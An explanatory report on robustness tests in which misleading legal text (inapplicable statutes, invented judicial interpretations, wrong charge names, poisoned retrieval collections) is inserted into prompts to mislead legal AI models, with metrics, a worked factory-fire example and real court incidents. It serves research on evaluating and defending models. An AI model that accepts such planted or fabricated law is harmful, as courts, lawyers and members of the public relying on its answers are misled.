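# How inapplicable statutes, invented authorities and wrong charge names mislead legal AI models

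## How a legal model applies law, and where false law can enter

Legal language models take a written prompt and generate text about law, such as an answer to a question, a draft document or a prediction of a court's decision. Some are general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, while others, such as Alibaba's Farui, have had extra training on legal material. The prompt contains the facts of a case or a question about them. Very often it also contains some law, which a user has typed in, a lawyer has pasted from a brief or a search system has fetched. Sometimes that law is wrong. A statute may be real but cover different conduct, a cited case may not exist, or the question may name the wrong offence. The false law can then lead the model to a wrong answer, even though the facts of the case have not changed.

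How much this matters depends on who relies on the answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three groups of users. Courts use models to sort incoming cases, draft documents and check verdicts for consistency. Lawyers use them for research, contract review and drafting. Members of the public ask what a statute means or how a procedure works. They are in the weakest position because they often cannot check the reply and tend to describe their problem vaguely.

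### The syllogism behind a legal decision

Judges in countries with a criminal code reason, at least on paper, by syllogism, a form of deduction that goes back to Aristotle. The major premise is the legal rule, such as the statute that defines an offence. The minor premise is the facts of the case, described in the terms the rule uses. The conclusion applies the rule to the facts. Several of the same researchers, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, a study that inserted misleading material into Chinese criminal cases, write the pattern as

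A ⇒ B, B ⇒ C ⊢ A ⇒ C

where ⇒ means "implies" and ⊢ means "from which it follows that". The formula is easiest to read with A as what happened, B as its legal description and C as the offence. The minor premise is then A ⇒ B (these events count as conduct of this legal kind) and the major premise is B ⇒ C (conduct of this kind is this offence).

In their example, a factory worker pours something in breach of the safety rules, a conveyor belt catches fire, and the fire destroys the facilities. The right charge is negligently causing a serious accident, though arson is tempting because somebody caused a fire.

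Arson and causing a serious accident by breaking safety rules carry very different sentences. *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2020), an English text of the code as of that December, lists arson under Articles 114 and 115, with a penalty of ten years in prison to death if it causes heavy losses. Article 134 covers anyone who breaks the rules on safety management in production and so causes an accident with heavy casualties or other serious consequences. Its maximum sentence is three years, or seven in extremely grave circumstances. A model that picks arson for this worker therefore sets a minimum of ten years, when the correct maximum would usually be three.

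The charges differ in the state of mind they require of the worker. Article 14 of the National People's Congress' *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) defines a crime as intentional when the person clearly knows that the act will cause socially harmful consequences and hopes for them or allows them. Article 15 covers a person who should have foreseen the harm but carelessly did not, or who foresaw it but believed it could be avoided. The worker may well have poured on purpose, but the test concerns his attitude to the fire, which he neither wanted nor accepted.

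Hu and colleagues choose the correct charge, but they reverse intent and negligence in explaining it, treating arson as the negligent crime and the worker's act as deliberate. They also rule out arson because it doesn't require a breach of safety rules or a factory worker. That argument fails because a provision with fewer conditions is easier to satisfy.

The second paragraph of Article 115 is a third candidate, which makes the case harder. It sets a prison term of three to seven years, or less in minor cases, for anyone who causes the same harm negligently. That seems to include a careless worker who burns down a plant, but Article 134 fits him more closely because it specifically covers accidents caused by breaches of production safety rules, and lawyers generally prefer the more specific provision.

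### The four elements of a crime

Chinese courts usually organise this kind of comparison under four headings. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the Four Elements Theory as dominant in Chinese criminal trials. Its central rule is that a case amounts to a crime only if it satisfies all four elements. The subject is the person or organisation that commits the act and can bear criminal responsibility. The subjective aspect is their mental state, either intent or negligence. The objective aspect is the conduct and its results and circumstances. The object, the term most likely to mislead an English reader, is the interest that the law protects, which in the factory case is public security, not the conveyor belt.

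| Element | The factory fire | Arson (Articles 114 and 115) | Negligently causing a serious accident (Article 134) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A factory worker | Anyone aged 14 or over | Anyone aged 16 or over who works under production safety rules |
| Subjective aspect | Careless about the risk of fire | Intent | Negligence |
| Objective aspect | Pouring in breach of safety rules; a fire destroys the facilities | Setting a fire that endangers public security | Breaking production safety rules and so causing a serious accident |
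| Object | Public security | Public security | Public security |

Only the mental state and the conduct distinguish these charges, since the object is not a point of difference and an adult factory worker can be the subject of either. Arson is therefore a "similar charge", researchers' term for an offence that lawyers easily confuse with the correct one because the facts overlap.

Filling in such a table takes more than the words of the statute. For *JUREX-4E*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had legal experts spend seven months writing out the elements of 155 Chinese charges from statutes, judicial interpretations, leading cases and academic writing. A robbery charge, for example, can depend on whether there was violence, but the word alone does not settle whether locking a door counts. In one reference case, a man lured his victim into a room, locked the door and took 170,000 yuan. The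 court held that locking the door was violence because it was enough to suppress the victim's resistance.

Liu and colleagues also had a language model write out the elements of six complicated crimes, with the statutes and a definition of each element in its prompt. Legal experts gave the model's versions an average of 3.96 out of 5, against 4.60 for the human-written ones. The widest gaps were in completeness and in coverage of the situations that matter most in practice. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model can interpret a statute incompletely even with the right text in its prompt, which plausibly makes it more likely to treat a neighbouring statute as applicable.

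The four-element scheme is not universal. Even in China, scholars debate a rival theory that takes the elements in a fixed order, and *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) notes that Germany, South Korea and Japan use *Tatbestand*, the legal definition of an offence, with an explicit split between objective and subjective elements. Experiments built on the four elements apply to those countries only by analogy, although the worker's intent would be at issue in any of them.

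### Predicting a judgment

In legal judgment prediction, the task in most of the criminal-law experiments, a model reads the facts of a case and predicts the outcome. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes the usual outcome in criminal work as a triplet of statutory articles, charge and sentence. For the factory fire, these would be Article 134, negligently causing a serious accident, and a sentence of normally no more than 36 months. Much of the research draws on CAIL2018, a collection of 2.6 million criminal cases that China's Supreme People's Court published. *JPO* (2026) introduces a newer set of cases because the earlier documents may not reflect current crimes or legal language.

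Some parts of the triplet are harder than others. *The Judge Variable* reviews results that include scores in the high 90s for the legal basis and very poor scores for the sentence, possibly because the models had to treat acquittals and prison terms as values of a single label.

*MultiJustice* (2025) instructs the model to simulate a judge, predict the charges and reply in a fixed format without explanation. J&H gives the model one correct charge and three similar ones, and requires only the number of the correct one. Neither of these short prompts requires the model to state a rule or match facts to elements. So the syllogism is a standard for assessing the answer, and the answer alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned that way. The model might choose the serious-accident charge just because its training data contained many factory fires with that label.

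A model's written explanation only partly shows how it reached its answer. *JPO* measures, among other things, whether a response contains four stages: fact extraction, statutory analysis, the charge and the sentence. But a model can write all four even if it chose its answer on other grounds. Hu and colleagues warn more generally in their survey that a legally correct answer can rest on invalid steps. Adding false law to the prompt tests the model's reasoning further, because matching facts to the elements of an offence gives a model much more basis for rejecting the arson statute than matching surface features does.

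### Retrieved law and invented law

Many legal AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to look up the rule instead of relying on the model's memory. The university textbook from the CAUL OER Collective compares this to giving the model a specialised reference library. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, 2026) divides the process into three steps: a search system finds passages in a collection of statutes, cases or other documents; the system adds them to the prompt; and the model writes its answer from them. Zhang regards RAG as the most robust structural remedy for models that make up law.

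The search is the weak point because it typically ranks passages by how closely they resemble the query, through shared words or numerical representations of meaning, and a provision can resemble a case without applying to it. For example, a search for a fire that destroyed a factory's facilities could easily put Article 115 first because it names arson, while Article 134 doesn't mention fire. This could happen even if no one acted in bad faith.

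People use the word "hallucination" for two different failures. A model invents law when it produces a non-existent case or statute with nothing false in the prompt. It accepts false law when its answer relies on false law in the prompt. Good retrieval helps prevent invention by giving the model real text to work from, but it protects much less against acceptance. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, an article from Harvard's *Journal of Law and Technology*, treats retrieved documents as external sources of truth, which is accurate only if the documents are true and apply to the case. The article also cites earlier research in which models did even worse when the query contained incorrect information.

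This report concerns legal models that accept false law, and invented law matters here because one AI system's invention can become another's input. English prosecutors recently cited a Court of Appeal case that does not exist. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges found this unsatisfactory but decided that it did not affect the outcome. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the reference may have come from an AI-generated search summary.

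Courts have also repeated invented cases in their orders. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) describes a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a trial judge's order, apparently drafted by a lawyer, relied on cases that an AI had probably made up. *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, by the law firm AALRR, describes the same thing happening in a California dispute over custody of a dog, where neither the parties nor the court checked the citations.

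In July 2026, India's Supreme Court quashed a verdict that rested on AI-generated precedents (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Supreme Court Quashes Verdict Based on AI-Generated Precedents*). *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026) reports that the court held judgments based on such precedents void. A court order that relies on an invented case is still an official document, and once a legal database holds it, a search system can retrieve it like any other. The next model's input then includes an invented case that a judge has relied on.

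### How false law gets in, and what it looks like

The simplest route is the user's own question. A worker who fears the worst may ask how many years he will get for arson, which puts the wrong charge in the prompt before the model has any facts. Another route is a document from the opposing party. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a reply brief that she had drafted largely or entirely with AI and had not verified. The brief contained quotations, citations and assertions that the underlying case law did not support. If opposing counsel had pasted it into a model and asked for a response, they would have unknowingly given the model false law. Search results are a third route, for the reasons above. The last is a tampered collection, where someone deliberately plants or edits a document in the store that the search system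 uses.

As for the forms, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, list five under the heading of "major-premise robustness", by which they mean that a model's decision should stay the same when someone adds misleading law and leaves the material facts and the applicable law alone. Applied to the factory fire, the five look like this:

- A similar but inapplicable statute. The prompt quotes Article 115 on arson, accurately.
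- A misleading legal reference. The prompt cites a real judgment against an arsonist as if it settled what happens to careless workers.
- A fabricated authority. The prompt cites a judicial interpretation, which no court ever issued, that classes every factory fire as arson.
- A wrong charge name. The question is whether the worker committed "arson or another crime".
- An irrelevant retrieved provision. The search returns Article 118, on sabotage of power and gas facilities, because the case also mentions facilities.

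These inputs break the syllogism in different places. Article 115 gives the model enough information to see that it does not apply, because arson requires intent and the worker was careless. If the model still answers "arson", it has misdescribed the facts, which is an error in the minor premise. The fabricated interpretation is harder to detect. The fire was in a factory, so the facts meet its condition, and "arson" follows validly from a rule that does not exist. Matching facts to elements will not reveal this error, however carefully it is done, so someone has to check whether the interpretation is real. A bare charge name states no conditions, so the model has to recall the definition of arson before it can compare it with the facts.

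Researchers have not covered the five items on the list evenly. The J&H experiments used inapplicable statutes and wrong charge names. Of these five, Chen and colleagues included only the fabricated authority in their own attack test. The list also has no separate entry for a real legal text whose dates or scope someone has altered, or for a law that has since lapsed. Either could pass a check that only confirms the source exists.

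In all of these cases, Article 134 remains the correct answer for the factory worker. Chen and colleagues contrast such additions with changes that should alter the decision, such as a change in mental state. If new evidence showed that the worker had set the belt on fire deliberately, the correct charge would be arson. A model that ignored everything added to the original facts would not be misled by the false law, but it would get the arson case wrong.

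## How experiments measure whether false law changed the answer

Researchers run the same case twice to test whether false law misleads a model. The clean version contains the facts and the question. The attacked version adds the misleading input without changing anything that affects the correct answer. If a model answers the factory fire case correctly in the first run but answers "arson" in the second, the added text is the likely cause.

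J&H follows this design. Hu and colleagues had ten law graduate students identify similar charges to serve as wrong options. The attack then promotes one of these charges, for example by placing its statute after the answer choices with a note that the model may refer to it.

A longer prompt might affect a model's answers regardless of what the added text means, so the same study also inserted harmless text. Adding "It was a fine day" to the facts changed each of the five models' accuracy by less than 2% of its original value. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain larger drops after a misleading statute is added.

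An answer can also change by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions to three models 20 times each, with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. These models date from 2024, and the questions were unusually hard, since each came from a US appeal on which the judges had split. A question also counted as inconsistent if just one of its 20 answers differed, so two single runs would disagree less often than these figures suggest. Still, some answers change without any attack, and experimenters can easily estimate how many by running the unaltered questions a second time.

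### One hundred cases, seven measures

Suppose a model answers 100 invented cases, each with one applicable statute. It gets 70 right without the attack and 52 right with it, including 50 that it gets right both times. The attack therefore turned 20 right answers wrong, while 2 answers changed from wrong to right and 28 were wrong both times.

The example needs two more assumptions. In 16 of the 28 cases that the model gets wrong both times, it gives the same wrong answer twice. In the 20 cases where the attack turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the model still names the correct statute but adds the one from the misleading text. Every other answer names a single statute.

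In the formulas below, N is the number of cases. The model answers C of them correctly in the clean run, A correctly in the attacked run and B correctly in both, and it gives the same answer in both runs for S of them. The last row counts statutes in the attacked runs, where G is the number that apply, P the number the model named and M the number it named correctly.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
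|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | C / N | 70% |
| Attack accuracy | A / N | 52% |
| Performance drop ratio | 1 − A / C | 25.7% |
| Attack success rate | (C − B) / C | 28.6% |
| Clean-correct retention rate | B / N | 50% |
| Invariance | S / N | 66% |
| Attack-aware F1 | 2M / (P + G) | 65.5% |

Hu and colleagues use the first three measures, and Chen and colleagues use the other four. F1 is a standard score that combines precision (the share of named statutes that are correct) with recall (the share of applicable statutes that the model named). Here the model named 120 statutes, including 72 of the 100 that applied, so precision is 60% and recall is 72%.

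The performance drop ratio is lower than the attack success rate because it subtracts the two answers that became correct by luck from the 20 that became wrong. If 20 wrong answers had become correct instead of two, the ratio would have been zero, even though the attack would still have made 20 correct answers wrong. The ratio can be negative when the added text helps, as a correct statute often does.

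The retention rate divides by all 100 cases, including the 30 that the model got wrong before the attack, so it can never exceed the original accuracy. A model with 20% accuracy that resisted every attack would score only 20%. Differences between two models on this measure therefore partly reflect their accuracy before the attack.

The attack success rate avoids that problem because it is calculated only from cases the model first got right, but it is unreliable when there are few such cases. In Chen and colleagues' prompt-injection test, the clean accuracy of their own system was between 5.4% and 11.4% in every group of cases, so each group's success rate rests on two to four cases. A different result in one case would change that rate by at least 25 percentage points.

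### When the answer should change

Invariance counts a wrong answer as a success if the answer stays the same. If a model answers "theft" to every case, including the factory fire, and none of the cases is a theft, it has perfect invariance but a retention rate of zero. Its attack success rate and performance drop ratio are undefined, because both would require dividing by zero.

Accuracy alone does not solve this, since a model that is right about every original case may still ignore new evidence. For this reason Chen and colleagues test two kinds of change. If x is the original case, τ(x) the modified one and f(x) the model's answer, the requirements are:

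- Should not change: f(τ(x)) = f(x). The addition is legally irrelevant, so the answer must stay the same.
- Should change: f(τ(x)) = y′, where y′ is the correct answer to the modified case.

One of their bribery cases illustrates the second requirement. The modified version adds, among other things, that a suspect surrendered, so Article 67 of the Chinese code, which allows a lighter punishment, now applies. A model that returns the same list of statutes has missed a material fact. If someone instead added an invented ruling to the original case, the first requirement would apply and the list should stay the same.

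In the paper's main text, the formula for "change alignment", which scores the second requirement, counts any change of answer, so a model that switched from bribery to theft when the suspect surrendered would get credit. The appendix describes a stricter score that checks the answer against the new correct statutes. Another measure, statute correctness, requires the whole new set of statutes to be exactly right.

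*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,478 pairs of case descriptions covering 261 Chinese charges. Each pair contains one version in which the facts establish the charge and another in which the researchers changed one decisive condition so that the facts no longer establish it. The study focuses on "guilty bias", the tendency to find the charge established in both versions.

A model can reduce false findings of guilt simply by finding guilt less often, so that error rate should be read alongside the rate at which the model rejects valid charges. Wang and colleagues tested a method that adds a defence-lawyer agent to the model GLM-4-9B. With this method, the model wrongly found the charge established in only 7.65% of the cases where it was not, but it also wrongly rejected 56.35% of the valid charges.

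Even two separate error rates do not show whether the model distinguished between the two versions of the same case. Among the pairs where the unmodified GLM model had found guilt in both versions, the defence-lawyer method corrected the unsupported finding in 88% and kept the supported one in 46%, but it did both in only 37%. The 37% is the most informative of the three figures for a legal user because it is the share of these pairs in which the decisive fact determined the outcome.

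Paired tests can also mislead, because a model can learn how the researchers made the pairs. After training on one part of this collection, models scored about 99% on the rest. The researchers then tested them on unsupported cases built differently, some with the decisive evidence removed and some with only an accusation left. The models still found the charge established in 94% to 97% of these cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned a shortcut specific to the way the pairs were written. A model trained to resist false law using one fixed set of misleading sentences could develop the same problem.

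### Multiple choice and exact matching

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score and leave little room for dispute. The format also inflates the model's score, because the correct answer is always on the list and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model that knew the answer to 60 cases and guessed at the other 40 would score 70 on average, the same as the model in the example above. Ten of those right answers would be lucky guesses, which an attack could easily overturn.

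The answer options can also reveal the correct answer. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from three sets of legal test items and showed the models only the options. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose correctly 65.4% of the time on average, and GPT-OSS 120B 59.8%. Familiarity with published test questions may explain some of this, but either way, a correct choice is weak evidence that the model applied a rule to facts.

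They also replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct". Gemini's average fell from 87.3% to 51.8%, and GPT-OSS's fell from 77.6% to 46.4%. So both models often chose a plausible wrong answer when the right one was missing, a failure that ordinary multiple-choice tests cannot detect.

Exact matching is much stricter, because one missing or extra statute makes the whole answer wrong. In LeCaRDv2, one of the collections that Chen and colleagues use, a case has 4.53 applicable statutes on average, many of them general provisions on matters such as surrender or repeat offending. A model that got each of four statutes right 80% of the time, independently, would produce the complete set in only 41% of cases. This strict scoring probably helps explain the very low clean accuracy in their attack test.

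Such strictness can hide the effect of false law as well as exaggerate it. If the model's clean answer already omits the provision on surrender, it is scored as wrong, and adding arson under attack doesn't change the score. One superfluous general provision also counts as a complete failure, even when the charge is right. F1 reduces both problems by giving partial credit, as it did for the 20 spoiled answers in the example. But it weights every statute equally, even though a wrongly added arson charge matters far more to a defendant than a missing provision on confiscating property.

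### A real citation that does not justify the claim

All of these measures need an answer key. Open-ended legal advice rarely has one, so a common substitute is to check whether the citations are real. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that this test is too weak. In their example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals in civil cases, but the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who believed the model might give up after 30 days, with another 30 left to appeal.

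Taranukhin and Shwartz propose to evaluate "legal warrant", a relation between a claim, the authority offered for it and the legal context. The authority must meet five criteria:

| The authority must | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Exist | A model cites an invented judgment |
| Apply in this context | A model cites the 30-day rule in a case against a federal agency |
| Be current on the relevant date | A model in 2026 relies on the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has overruled |
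| Have the status that the answer gives it | A model presents a dissenting opinion as binding |
| Support the claim | A model says that missing a bankruptcy appeal deadline deprives the court of jurisdiction, and cites a rule that only sets the deadline |

The arson article in the factory case fails only because it does not apply to the facts.

To try out the scheme, the two researchers wrote three answers to each of six questions and labelled the 42 pairs of claim and authority in them. All 18 answers, including some that gave the wrong deadline, passed the checks for real and relevant sources. The researchers wrote the answers to produce such failures, so the exercise does not measure how often real systems fail. It does show that the labels can separate a source that justifies the claim from one that is only relevant.

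Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a test with 250 questions requires 125 to 250 hours of expert work, while J&H could score thousands of cases by comparing option numbers.

The answer key must also be current. *NitiBench+* (2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers. Only nine record the version of the statute, and none grades a model on the version. After an amendment, such a benchmark could mark a model wrong for applying the law in force.

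### When is it an error to follow the text?

Calling an answer an error implies that the model could have done better with the information it had. A model given an inapplicable statute, such as the arson article, clearly could have, because it can compare the statute with the facts and reject it.

Invented or altered text is a harder case because it may not look wrong. Suppose a prompt quotes Article 134 with a basic maximum of five years instead of three. The change could be a forgery or an amendment passed after the model's training ended. The model should reject a forgery and follow an amendment, even though the two prompts might be identical.

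Other researchers treat following the changed text as the correct behaviour. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to 31 types of statutory revision. According to the summary of its results in *TW-LegalBench* (2026), the models tended to fall back on outdated law from their training. A model that always followed the prompt would avoid that mistake, but it would also accept every forgery.

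Molfetta and colleagues make their test of altered EU legal texts fairer by telling the models in the prompt that they may discount context that seems incomplete, irrelevant or misleading. They also ask the same questions with no text, to measure what the models can answer from memory, and build three indices by comparing the runs. If a model answers correctly from memory but wrongly with the altered text, it probably had enough information to detect a conflict, though detecting one would not establish which version is in force.

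A careful lawyer given false legal text would say that it differs from the law as they know it and ask where it came from. Taranukhin and Shwartz's scoring scheme gives credit for warning the user, asking for a missing fact or correcting a false premise. A multiple-choice test gives no credit for these responses, and a test that lets the model decline must count wrong picks and needless refusals separately. When a multiple-choice test uses an invented ruling, a high attack success rate therefore mostly measures how much the model relies on the text in its prompt. The same rate for an inapplicable statute is stronger evidence of bad legal reasoning.

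## Inapplicable statutes and wrong charge names in criminal cases

J&H is still the most direct test of how a wrong statute or charge name affects a model's judgment of a criminal case. Hu and colleagues designed it to test whether models reason from legal rules or react to particular words. They based their attacks on mistakes that occur in legal practice, such as typing errors and retrieving the wrong statute. They argue that a competent judge would reach the same decision despite such mistakes.

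The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are for an earlier generation of models. The comparisons between attacks will probably stay valid longer than the scores.

### The cases and the attacks

The cases come from CAIL2018 and from LEVEN, a collection of Chinese criminal cases in which annotators marked the legally significant events. The main results are for LEVEN. The CAIL2018 results, which Hu and colleagues call "quite similar", appear only in a supplement.

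The three wrong options in each question are charges similar to the correct one, which makes the test much harder than one with random wrong options. If a worker causes a factory fire, almost any model can rule out bribery, but to choose between arson and negligently causing a serious accident, it has to work out what the worker intended.

The attacks target the rule, the facts or the step from both to a conclusion. In the factory case, one attack on the rule would print Article 115 on arson below the four options and tell the model it may refer to the article. The other would omit the article and put the word "arson" into the question. An attack on the facts would add elements of arson to the account of the fire. Attacks on the last step include a wrong opinion from a supposed expert, which tests the model's deference more than its knowledge of law.

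Hu and colleagues also ran the questions with the correct statute added. Without that comparison, a drop in performance after adding a wrong statute could just mean that the model handles statutory text badly.

### One model and two statutes

The results for LLaMA3, an open model from Meta, show how much depends on which statute the prompt contains:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and four charges | 0.679 | |
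| The same, with the correct statute | 0.834 | +15.5 points |
| The same, with a similar charge's statute | 0.471 | −20.8 points |

LLaMA3 lost 30.6% of its original accuracy when given the wrong statute. The gain from the correct statute is harder to interpret. LLaMA3 may have remembered the law poorly but applied it well once it had the text, or it may have just chosen the charge that matched the statute. It would score 100% with the correct statute and zero with the wrong one if it always matched the charge to the statute, and its original 67.9% with either if it ignored the statute.

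LLaMA3 falls between these extremes. For every 1,000 cases, it answered 834 correctly when given the correct statute and 471 when given the similar one, so in at least 363 cases it was right with the first and wrong with the second. The facts were the same both times, so apart from some random variation, the change of statute caused those answers to differ.

LLaMA3 followed the correct statute more readily than the wrong one. The correct statute fixed a net 155 of its 321 original errors (48%), while the wrong one spoiled a net 208 of its 679 correct answers (31%). LLaMA3 may sometimes have detected that the wrong statute did not fit. Another possible explanation is that the cases it first got wrong were probably the ones where it was least confident, so any hint would change those answers more easily. Accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

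They do allow a rough calculation of when adding a statute improves accuracy. Suppose a search system attaches one statute to each case, either the correct one or one for a similar charge. If the statute is correct with probability *p*, LLaMA3's expected accuracy is 0.834*p* + 0.471(1 − *p*), which exceeds the original 0.679 only if *p* is above 0.573. So a search that found the right statute in half of the cases would make LLaMA3 less accurate than it is with no search, at least on questions like these.

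### Why a name did more harm than a statute

In four of the five models, naming the wrong charge in the question reduced accuracy more than supplying the full text of the wrong statute. This seems odd at first, because the statute contains far more information, all of it about the wrong offence.

But the statute's text also contains the conditions that the facts fail to meet, so the model can use them to reject the statute. With only a charge name, the model has to recall those conditions, and it may not attempt to. This could explain why the statute does less harm.

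The two attacks also put the misleading text in different places. The inapplicable statute comes after the options as optional reading, while the wrong charge name is part of the question and makes it a leading question. "Which of these four charges is correct?" favours none of the charges, but "Did the worker commit arson or another crime?" singles out arson and suggests that the asker already suspects it. The model cannot set the name aside as it could an optional reference, because it has to read the question to know what to do.

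A third possibility is that models simply match wording. The answer options are charge names, so a charge name in the question can repeat an option word for word, while a statute may describe the same conduct in different words.

Some of the damage may come from the change in wording rather than the particular name, because any rewording of a question can change a model's answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) used cases from the European Court of Human Rights to ask five open models whether a state had violated a given article of the European Convention, then asked again in different words with the same meaning. The verdict changed in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases, depending on the model. Each model was tested on only 30 cases, so these percentages represent about four to seven changed verdicts per model.

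J&H has no such control for the name attack, because it added its harmless sentence about the weather to the facts and left the question unchanged. If rewording the question changed a fifth of LLaMA3's answers to another option at random, the model would lose 13.6 points of accuracy and regain about 2. The net loss of around 11 points would be more than half the loss caused by the wrong statute. The one-fifth rate comes from yes-or-no questions about European human rights law, so it may not carry over to Chinese charges, but a comparison between a reworded question and an optional reference should allow for the effect of rewording.

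Sadhu and colleagues also offer a little evidence that a name matters less when it only appears in the text. In a set of US cases where the model must choose the correct holding, they replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". The model's choice changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases. This fits the leading-question explanation, though inserting a neutral placeholder is a much milder change than inserting the name of a rival offence.

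The leading question and the missing conditions seem the most plausible explanations, but J&H changes too many things at once to separate them. A better experiment would test the wrong name and the wrong statute in both the optional note and the question. It would also include a reworded question that names no charge. If the name still did more harm in the optional note, the form of the question could not be the whole explanation.

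### Adding another offence's elements to the facts

One of J&H's attacks on the facts adds the elements of another offence, which reduced accuracy by up to 36.67%. Hu and colleagues count every resulting change from a right answer to a wrong one as a failure. But the elements of an offence are what make conduct that offence, so adding them may change the case and its correct answer.

Whether it does depends on the sentence. Here are three that someone might add to the factory fire:

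- "Arson requires intent." This states a rule and adds nothing to what happened, so the charge stays the same.
- "The fire endangered public security." This is an element of arson, but the correct charge shares it, so again nothing changes.
- "The worker knew that the belt would catch fire and let it happen." Now the worker accepted the result, which is intent under the Chinese code, and "arson" becomes a reasonable answer.

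A crime requires all four elements, so adding one is not always enough to change the offence. But similar charges share most of their elements, and where they differ in only one, a single sentence of text can move the case from one offence to the other. The objection is therefore strongest for similar charges, which J&H uses.

*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* uses such additions for the opposite purpose, to test whether a model changes its answer when it should. An and colleagues took 200 cases of forcible seizure (snatching property) and added that the defendant was "armed with a knife". A weapon coerces the victim and makes the offence robbery. They also ran the same cases with "armed with a baton", a rarer phrase with the same legal effect, and made similar changes to cases of theft and traffic accidents.

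The models were text classifiers, older and much smaller than those in J&H. One of them, BERT, kept the original charge in only 14.5% of the knife cases but in 88% of the baton cases. A baton is perhaps a slightly less obvious weapon, but that hardly explains the gap. BERT seems to have learned to associate knives with robbery without learning why. When the facts of a fatal traffic accident were changed to place it on a road closed for construction, the charge should have become negligent homicide, but each of the five models kept the original charge in at least 79.5% of cases.

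Reacting to familiar phrases could produce both kinds of error. A model that does this will change its answer when someone adds a phrase typical of arson, whether or not the law requires a change, and will keep its answer when a decisive fact appears in unfamiliar words. So despite the objection, some of J&H's 36.67% probably reflects real mistakes. But some of it may reflect models responding correctly to a new fact, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the error that this attack caused.

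A better test would need legal experts to confirm, for each case, that the added sentence leaves the charge unchanged. It would also need companion cases in which the added sentence changes the charge. J&H lacks these, and Chen and colleagues point out that it studies only changes meant to preserve the answer. The two attacks on the rule do not have this problem, because Article 115 does not describe what the worker did. They are therefore the stronger evidence, even though the attack on the facts produced a large drop.

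### Why similar charges are the weak point

Models confused similar offences long before anyone attacked them with false law. *Knowledge-aware Method for Confusing Charge Prediction* (2020) describes a case in which two men lured a factory owner to an empty room on the pretext of a business deal and handcuffed him to a window railing. They made him sign a note to his finance office, which then paid them 80,000 yuan. The correct charge was robbery, but six earlier models all predicted kidnapping, presumably because the handcuffs and the empty room are typical of kidnappings.

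Models confuse similar articles of law partly because the articles use similar language. *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2020) explains that earlier systems learned separately, for each article, which words in the facts to focus on. For similar articles, they ended up focusing on much the same words and so had little basis for choosing between them. The paper proposes grouping similar articles and training the model on what distinguishes the articles within each group.

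Training on past cases can also teach a model to rely on a clue that is usually right. An and colleagues found that Lawformer, a model trained on Chinese legal cases, associated the phrase "did not pay back money" with misappropriation of funds. This association is often sound because failing to return the money is part of the offence's definition. In one case, the defendant's failure to pay came only after the investigation began, when the crime was already complete, but Lawformer still treated the sentence describing that failure as part of the criminal conduct.

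Models have particular difficulty with mental state. An and colleagues deleted every sentence about it from descriptions of seven easily confused crimes, and their five models still gave the same charge in 67% to 88% of cases. This is sometimes reasonable, since an account of a robbery usually implies intent. But in the factory worker's case, mental state rules out arson. If a model gives mental state little weight, the requirement of intent will not stop it from applying the arson article, even when it is given the definition of the offence.

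Larger language models do better, especially when they can compare both offences. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly 14,000 cases from three confusing pairs: fraud and extortion, embezzlement and misappropriation of public funds, and abuse of power and dereliction of duty. The model chose the right charge 88.7% of the time from the facts alone. The relevant statutory articles raised this to 92.1%, and expert descriptions of the elements of both charges raised it to 93.1%.

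These results contrast with LLaMA3's drop to 47.1%, although the scores are not comparable because the models, the cases and the number of options differ. The prompts also differ. Liu and colleagues' expert descriptions cover both offences, so the model can look for the element that separates them. J&H's attack supplies the law for only one offence, and it is the wrong one. A prompt containing both Article 134 and Article 115 would probably mislead far fewer models about the factory fire.

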